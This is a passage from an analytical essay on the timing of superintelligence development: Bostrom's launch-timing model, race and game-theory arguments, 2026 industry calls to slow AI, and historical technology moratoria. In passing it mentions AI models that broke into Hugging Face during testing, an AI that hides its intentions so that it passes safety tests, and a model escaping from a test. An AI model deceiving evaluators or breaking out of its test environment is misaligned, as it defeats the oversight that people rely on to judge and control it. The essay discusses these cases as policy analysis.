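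The strangest result is that if safety research lowers the risk of extinction by only 1% of its current level each year, people should launch immediately even at a 50% risk. Waiting a year would lower the risk only to 49.5%, which adds 7 years to life expectancy, but the delay itself takes away 16.5. Halving the risk would take 69 years, and most people alive today would be dead by then. With a starting risk of 50%, it is best to launch immediately if progress is below about 2.3% a year. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because researchers soon finish most of the work. The longest wait from that starting risk is about 9.6 years, at progress of 7% to 8% a year.

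Pessimism about alignment research can therefore be a reason to hurry, though most supporters of a ban conclude the opposite. But it stops being one when the risk is high enough, and Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain. With a 99% risk and 1% progress, the best wait is 35.5 years, close to the time their plan for enhanced researchers would need. With a 99% risk and no progress, it is best never to launch. So people who share their estimates can accept the model and still support a long halt.

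The exact launch date also matters less than it appears from the table. A reader of the paper calculated the effect of giving up 10% of people's life expectancy to make the launch safer. With an initial risk of 20% and 10% progress, the wait would grow from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. People would still expect to live about 1,000 more years. Someone who cares even a little about humanity's survival for its own sake would probably accept the longer wait.

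### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows how they change the best wait when the initial risk is 50%. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version of the model | 1% progress | 10% progress | 50% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
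| Life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Moderate risk aversion | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting makes the largest difference. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Superintelligence then makes the future less than twice as valuable, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97% to 44%. A 3% rate is steep, since a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year today. But anyone who cares that much less about the distant future has no reason to accept the very high risks.

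If life after the launch is twice as good, the best launch date moves earlier again. This effect has a limit, because a better life afterwards also makes it more important to survive the launch. With 3% discounting and 10% progress, even an infinitely good life would justify an immediate launch only if the risk was below about 34%. Once the difference in quality is large, discounting can also start to favour an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

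Risk aversion here means that extra years matter less to someone who already expects many. Bostrom uses a coefficient of 0.26, from research in health economics, which makes a life 35 times as long about 14 times as valuable. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. A person with this coefficient would also refuse, but would accept if winning multiplied their remaining life by a little more than 2.5. Someone with 40 years left would then accept a 50% chance of dying tonight for a 50% chance of living 102 more years instead of 40. Many people would surely refuse, so the coefficient may be too low for gambles of this size.

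### Pausing once the system exists

So far safety has improved at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers will be able to study the actual system and use it to help with their work. He calls this a "safety windfall". Later progress slows down as the easier problems run out. One of his scenarios starts with AGI already available and has four stages:

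| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Fourth | unlimited | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

In this scenario, the best pause before deployment is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%. A 50% risk would fall to 26% in that time, and another five years would lower it only to 20%, which isn't worth the additional deaths and delay. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

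The windfall can also make it worth reaching AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the initial risk is 50%. Developers would do best to skip the five years, if they could, and launch after a 1.3-year pause. The risk at launch would be 26% instead of 20%, but everyone would get the benefits five years earlier. If the initial risk were 80%, it would be better to take the full five years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly to AGI, then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

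The second half of this advice is easier to defend than the first, because a month of work on the real system plausibly teaches researchers more than a month of work on its predecessors. But the model's numbers are assumptions, and they largely determine the result. The pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years each end when one of the assumed stages ends. If safety instead improved by a steady 10% a year, the best wait from an initial risk of 50% would be 8.4 years.

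Hurrying to AGI is also attractive in the model partly because an AI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it. This assumption already looks doubtful, since the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous when AGI arrives, for example because of new bioweapons. When he doubles the ordinary death rate during the pause, the best pause at a 20% risk shrinks from 1.3 years to under seven months. But if the danger came from the system itself, that would also be a reason not to hurry to build one.

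Bostrom admits that there may be no single moment of launch. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, the pause is due now, and companies are already selling the systems they would need to hold back.

### Letting tests decide the date

A fixed launch date is a poor plan if developers learn more about the danger as they go. In another version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Developers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing a test. Developers launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they go badly.

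In the scenario with the four stages above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario where progress in the third stage is twice as fast, testing brings the launch forward by about two years and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom attributes the small gains to tests that are infrequent and not very sensitive. The model also assumes that a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail a test. An AI that hid its intentions would pass too often, and developers who followed this policy would then launch early when they ought to wait.

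### Old and young, rich and poor

The best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live. With a 50% risk and 10% progress, the formula gives a wait of about four months for a person with ten years left and nearly 13 years for a person with 60. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories do, favours an earlier launch. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

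Whether the old or the young get extra weight depends on what makes someone badly off. The old get it if being badly off means having few years left, and the young get it if it means having lived only a few years. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because they have lived fewer years.

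Others may think that nobody loses much by dying after about 70. On that view, the old would gain little from a launch while the young would risk losing a normal lifespan, so the best wait would be much longer. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. Even so, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This supports the view that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. Bostrom expects concern for grandchildren, which favours waiting, to be roughly balanced by young people's concern for their parents and grandparents.

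### The assumed benefits and death rate

One reader complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed it was "somewhat arbitrary" and said it only illustrated how life expectancy can rise despite a high risk. In the basic model, a larger figure would change little. With a 50% risk and 10% progress, even a billion years would shorten the best wait only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. A much smaller figure would matter more. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the best wait would be about 20 years, and at 1% progress the best wait would be 74 years instead of zero.

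The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in a hundred got it and the rest still had 40 years, average life expectancy after a launch would be about 54 years and the cut-off would fall from 97% to 25%. The other 99 would share the risk and gain nothing. Bostrom does not model who would get the treatments. He also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which would lower the cut-offs further. But he notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could accept a higher probability of misalignment.

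Another objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a scenario in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI exists, before anyone deploys it. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause then grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if the discount rate is 1.5% instead of 3%. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so it doesn't affect his main results. When readers pressed him, he replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly and that few people sign up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. He agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, and suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity medicine.

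The model also makes a short wait before launch look about three times as deadly as it is, because it assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year among the world's eight billion people. At the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, the real number is about 62 million, or 0.8% of the population, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now.

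With a death rate of 0.8% instead of 2.5%, the best wait from a 50% risk at 10% progress is about 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch is about 6% instead of 19%. The true wait would be somewhat shorter than 20 years because today's population would age in the meantime. At 1% progress, launching at once is no longer best. The more elaborate versions also use 2.5%, so their waits are probably too short as well.

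### Whether people want this gamble

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the model reflects what people want. He imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects the person to dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of the model could say that people are confused about their own interests. Haggstrom calls that paternalism. He accepts some kinds of paternalism, but not one that offers people longer lives at a 95% risk of killing them all.

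Haggstrom doesn't cite a survey, and a bewildered first reaction isn't a considered preference. People do accept some risk of death for much smaller rewards. By Jones's figures, they would take a 1% risk for about $100,000, so it would be odd to refuse the same risk for centuries of healthy life. But Haggstrom's point is much stronger against the higher cut-offs. Anyone who would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and an extended life, however long, has a cut-off below 50%.

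The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a related objection. People want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and their surroundings to make sense to them, and a count of healthy years leaves most of this out. Bostrom replied that he had discussed concern for children, and that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk. He added that AI might help people understand the world, and that most people already don't understand most of the technology they use. He also said he wouldn't defend the existing-people view as the correct one. He regards it as one part of a more complex ethics and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies.

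Answering one part of a question at a time is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but readers can easily mistake a partial answer for a complete one. Kulveit predicted that people would cite the paper as general support for speeding up AI, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one about future generations for later.

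### The deal that kills 97%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in the model can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A reader pointed out that if people should accept a 97% chance that everyone dies, they should also accept a deal that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Most people would find that deal monstrous. Yet it is better than the original gamble for anyone who cares about the future of humanity, because the survivors could have children.

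Bostrom answered that 97% is only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, not a level of acceptable risk. The simple model ignores much else that matters, including how benefits and harms are distributed. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery would also be unfair in a way that a shared fate is not, because some people would die while others would live enormously long lives.

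The first reply is correct about the 97%, but the reader pointed out that the later models raise the same problem with smaller numbers. With a 50% initial risk and 5% progress, people following the timing formula would launch at a risk of 32%, and few would agree to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. The distinction between killing and allowing doesn't fully answer this, because launching a superintelligence is also something particular people would do to everyone else. The point about fairness is a better reply because it gives a reason to prefer the gamble to the lottery, but it doesn't show that either is acceptable.

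### Who could follow the advice

Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. Nobody fully controls the launch date, and he lists more than a dozen ways an attempted pause could backfire. He thinks the safest kind of pause is for the leading developer to use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, while the best pause in his four-stage scenario is often more than a year. A developer that stopped for that long would probably lose its lead before it had finished the safety work.

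## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to someone less careful. Many developers who fear superintelligence give this as their reason for building it. They expect somebody to build it whatever they do, so they think careful people should get there first. Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives a prominent version of the argument, which has four premises.

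1. Somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever any one developer or country decides.
2. How it turns out depends a great deal on who builds it first.
3. We would be more careful, or less tyrannical, than whoever would otherwise be first.
4. By joining the race, we would not add more danger than our care removes.

For the first premise, Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and takes little more than data and a lot of computing power. If one company refused to build it, he says, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the prize is enormous and nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. He therefore calls the idea of stopping, or even substantially slowing, "fundamentally untenable".

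The claim that someone else will build AGI anyway has much better evidence for one company than for a whole country or the world. Several companies have the money and skill to replace any one that dropped out. We can only guess whether China would continue if the United States stopped, and Amodei bases his guess on the Chinese government's incentives.

On the second and third premises, Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, which could use AI to watch its citizens and perhaps to dominate other countries. In an intelligence explosion, a small lead might keep growing. But a democracy would not necessarily be more careful than an autocracy, and could lose control of its AI through haste. Amodei also lists democratic governments and AI companies, including his own, among those who might misuse AI to gain power.

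His solution is to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He thinks this would slow China by a few years, which democratic countries could use to build more carefully and still finish first.

### When stopping is the better choice

A simple game shows when the race argument works. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to build superintelligence. Each scores 0 if life stays as it is now. If only one builds and survives, it gains 20 by dominating the other, which loses 20. If both build and survive, neither dominates and both score 0. If there is a catastrophe, both lose 100.

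Suppose first that building carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, whether one country builds or both do. If A builds alone, its expected score is 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100, or 14. In each cell below, A's score comes first.

| Risk of 5% | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −24, 14 |
| A builds | 14, −24 | −5, −5 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether B stops (14 instead of 0) or builds (−5 instead of −24). The same is true for B, so both build and end up at −5, although both would have preferred to stop together and get 0.

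Now suppose that the risk is 30%.

| Risk of 30% | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −44, −16 |
| A builds | −16, −44 | −30, −30 |

If either of two countries, A and B, builds AGI now, both end up worse off than they are today. If B stops, A does best to stop too. But if B builds, A still prefers to build, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe either way and at least avoids domination by B. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side will stop if it is confident enough that the other will.

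With these scores, the game changes from one type to the other at a risk of one in six. The scores are invented, and different scores would give a different threshold. Someone who takes the impersonal view might score extinction at −1,000, which would lower the threshold to about 2%. So two governments could agree about the risk and still be playing different games. If A sees an assurance game and B sees a prisoner's dilemma, B will build whatever A does, and A will build in response.

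The confidence A needs also depends on the risk. At a 30% risk, A should stop if it thinks B is at least 47% likely to stop. That threshold rises to 80% at a 20% risk and falls to 20% at a 50% risk. Inspections that let A see what B is doing could therefore be enough to get both to stop.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A would gain by building even if it were certain that B had stopped. Inspections can still help if they are fast enough for B to notice A cheating and start building before A gains a lead. A could then expect −5 from cheating instead of 14, and would do better to keep the agreement.

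The tables also depend on the fourth premise of the race argument, that two builders are no more dangerous than one. This premise often goes unstated. If B building alone creates a 30% risk, and A's joining raises it above 44% because both sides hurry, A would do better to stop even if B continued.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition between teams to build the first AI affects safety. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team whose skill minus safety is highest wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety, so a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause one.

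"Racing to the Precipice" finds that adding teams to a race to build AI can increase the danger, as can greater enmity between them. More surprisingly, the risk also rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

The table shows the model's results when skill varies between 0 and 2 and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
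|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead of the next team, it can set its safety at 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. With more teams, the gap between the best two is usually smaller. Without information about skill, a team can't tell whether it needs to reduce safety to win, and with only two teams, doing so isn't worthwhile.

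Enmity matters because a team that finds a rival's success acceptable has less reason to take risks. If the teams considered a rival's success half as good as their own, the risk with five fully informed teams would fall from 67% to 45%. This is an argument against describing a rival's victory as a total disaster, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did in September 2026 when he said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

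The finding about information concerns what teams know about each other's skill, so it doesn't count against inspections. Inspectors could check whether a company had kept to an agreement without telling its rivals how far ahead it was. The model also leaves out agreements, because no team in it can choose to stop. This makes it better evidence about the danger of a race than about whether people could end one.

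### A belief that helps make itself true

In his January essay, Amodei calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Critics can say much the same about the belief that somebody will build superintelligence anyway. In the assurance game, a country builds if it expects its rival to build, so when both countries expect this, both build and the expectation comes true. Bessent said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", but a government that acts on this prediction never finds out whether its rival would have paused if it had paused first.

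One reply is that the expectation can be self-fulfilling and still be accurate. A small company that stopped believing in the race would just drop out, and the race would go on. This reply is good for a small company but weaker for the largest developers and for governments, because they can offer to stop if others do and can pay for ways to check that everyone has stopped. People have also held back from other tempting technologies, so the belief that someone else will build AGI anyway should be examined.

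### Whether being first makes anyone safer

A careful developer that wins the race still has to make its system safe. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and says "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". If no one knows how to align a superintelligence, who wins may matter much less than the second premise suggests.

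Joining the race can also make competitors less careful. Suppose a careless developer with no competition would take its time and create a 30% risk. A careful developer then enters, with a 20% risk of its own and an even chance of finishing first. If the competition pushes the careless developer's risk up to 45%, the average risk becomes 32.5%, which is higher than if the careful developer had stayed out. Its entry would have lowered the average only if the careless developer's risk had stayed below 40%.

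Amodei replies that a careful company also changes how its rivals behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he says his "Race to the Top" means making good practices attractive enough for others to copy, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field.

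This is a plausible way to spread safety practices that take little time or money. It is less likely to work for a precaution that delays a company by months, because a rival that doesn't copy it gains those months. The evidence that the benefit outweighs the acceleration is mostly Amodei's account of his company.

### When safety work makes the fall worse

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne go further and argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that safety work may do harm. They assume that AI systems will eventually fail, that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and that safety work lets systems become more powerful before they fail. If these assumptions are true, safety work increases the expected damage. Similarly, a climber who is bound to fall will be hurt more if good equipment lets them get higher first.

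Suppose that without safety work, an AI would soon cause a disaster that killed 10,000 people, and the shock would make everyone stop developing AI. With safety work, development would continue until AI either became permanently safe or killed all eight billion people. Counting only expected deaths among people alive now, safety work would be worthwhile only if the chance of AI killing everyone was below 1 in 800,000.

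One reply is that failure may not be inevitable, but avoiding it would require extremely good safety, because even a 1% chance of failure each year compounds to 63% over a century. A better reply is that some safety work limits the damage when a system fails. A reliable way to shut a system down is useful even if it eventually misbehaves, though it may also encourage the system's owners to build a more powerful one.

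The example also assumes that an early disaster would make people stop. The Hugging Face break-in was an early failure that injured nobody. OpenAI paused parts of its development, then released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing the incident. So people may learn less from a small failure than the argument assumes, although they might learn more from a deadly one. The break-in did change some minds, and Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

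Cappelen and his co-authors therefore don't show that safety work is harmful in general. Their argument is most worrying for work that makes a model reliable enough to sell but doesn't make its more powerful successors safe. A company that joins the race in order to do safety work should be able to explain why its own work is different.

### The calls to slow down

Developers began to question the first premise publicly in mid-2026. On 4 June Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or temporarily pause AI development together. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, made the case in a post, warning that AI might soon be able to design its own successors (Quartz, 2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that days earlier the company had reportedly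 filed to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a one-sentence open letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later reported more than 1,290. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped with the wording.

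The signatories said that competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, but it could equally be an assurance game. In both games, every company prefers a joint halt to a race, but only in an assurance game would a company stop if its rivals did. Signing a letter doesn't show which game the companies are in, because a company that secretly planned to cheat would have the same reason to sign.

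Critics called the signatories naive about China and accused them of wanting rules that would protect their own companies, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. Part of the reason, as the payoff tables show, is that a company that stops alone may only lose its lead to a rival. But a company can sometimes manage a short pause, as OpenAI did in the summer.

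Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities, though not a halt to training. His reasons were the break-in and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

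His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that others could verify the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators.

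The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slower race does benefit whoever is ahead, which is a reason to have someone else set the limits but doesn't show that limits are a bad idea. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, doubted the companies' sincerity because OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

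The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An accord like this doesn't solve either game, because a company that breaks its promise keeps whatever lead it gains.

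In November Amodei proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The shortest optimal pause in Bostrom's four-stage scenario, for an initial risk of only 5%, is slightly longer than 90 days, although Amodei's wait would recur with each model. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked on the same day for strict limits. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

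Amodei still makes the race argument. He describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The main change is in his view of the race between companies. In January he already hoped that laws and industry standards could manage it, and his rivals now say publicly that they want this too. The case for continuing therefore depends more on the race with China.

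### What the United States and China have agreed

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says they planned the next round of talks for November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

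These measures neither limit what either country may build nor let one inspect the other's data centres, so they provide little of the assurance a joint halt would need. They could still affect what each government believes about the risk. If American officials learned that a Chinese model had escaped from a test, or Chinese officials learned the same about an American model, both sides might come to see the race as an assurance game.

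The leaders of the US and China currently describe the danger differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports. Xi's remark makes Bessent's certainty that China won't pause harder to justify, though it doesn't prove that China would stop, since a government could say this and keep building. A government that thinks the risk is small has little reason to make an offer that would test whether China would pause.

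Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to withhold advanced chips. The chip controls may buy time, but he wrote in his January essay that democracies should use that time to "comfortably beat the autocracies". A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to expect the United States to build superintelligence as soon as it could, and in both payoff tables China's best response would be to build it too. To get China to stop, American negotiators would probably have to offer a halt that bound their own companies equally and that Chinese inspectors could check.

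## Technologies that people refused, paused or built

Developers who say that someone else will build superintelligence anyway are predicting that people won't hold back. Past technologies provide some evidence about whether that prediction is right. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, thought people could hold back. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) called for "relinquishment" of the most dangerous work in genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things from individual atoms and molecules).

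Joy singled out these fields because their products, such as an engineered germ or a tiny robot, might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and large factories, while the new technologies might need little more than knowledge, so a small group could misuse them. Joy thought defences, such as a shield of protective nanomachines, would be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop.

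His main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Such weapons would take enormous effort to develop, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer without them. The same reasoning applies in part to AI, because a trained model is expensive to create but easy to copy if someone steals it. But the American government already had nuclear weapons and expected to gain little from biological ones, whereas AI developers expect to gain a great deal. The American decision also didn't stop the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

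### Kurzweil's reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, accepted that the dangers were real, but in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) he objected to giving up whole fields. Nanotechnology, for example, comes from many unconnected projects and a trend towards smaller parts across all of industry. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. It would also mean telling cancer patients that nobody would develop their treatments.

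Kurzweil supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Another example was a design in which such machines would have to get their instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Joy wrote only of technologies that are "too dangerous", so the two men may have been closer than their essays suggest. Kurzweil thought any disagreement between them was about how narrow a ban should be.

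Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which he estimated did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. But programmers learned to stop viruses by studying thousands of infections, and people might not survive the first few mistakes with a deadly self-copying machine. His point about driving work underground is better, but it depends on how easily the work can be hidden. It applies more to biology, since a terrorist might hide a laboratory in a garage, than to leading AI models, which currently can't be trained in one.

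*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, calls relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that would become frightening if governments enforced it. Its evidence is that nuclear weapons spread even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. However, only nine states have them today, far fewer than could have built them.

### Whether a refusal can last

Bostrom (2009) argues in *The Future of Humanity* that refusing a technology only delays the capabilities it would provide. His "technological completion conjecture" is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that if one route is closed, general progress will open another or make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He allows that the conjecture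 could be false, because some technologies might be possible but too difficult ever to develop, and people might never develop others even though they could.

If the conjecture is true, people can avoid ever building superintelligence only if nearly all research stops. They can still delay it, because the conjecture sets no date for when a capability will arrive. It also doesn't imply that anyone will use the capability. Past refusals can't refute the conjecture, since somebody may still build what was refused.

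*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless at least one of three present conditions changes. The conditions are that states can't reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

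Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would then have had to explain the danger to persuade colleagues not to publish, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed every physics department, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because of this lucky fact about physics.

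Bostrom thinks that giving up technology in general would be a catastrophe in itself, but giving up particular lines of research can be sensible. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for instance, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. He would also speed up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones.

A refusal might become much more expensive to enforce as the technology got cheaper. If training a superintelligence one day took only an ordinary computer, a permanent ban might need something like the surveillance system Bostrom describes, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Bostrom mostly leaves aside the objections to such a system, which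 are obvious and serious.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread cancer genes. Mertz dropped the experiment (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). But two years later another student from the same laboratory helped to clone frog DNA in *E. coli*, so her refusal did not delay the technique for long.

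A collective halt followed in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until they had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. One type gave bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

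Many scientists protested the moratorium on risky recombinant DNA experiments, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium was easier to accept because it was narrow. In the DNA Learning Center interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg says the letter never asked the whole field to stop and that a wide variety of experiments could go ahead.

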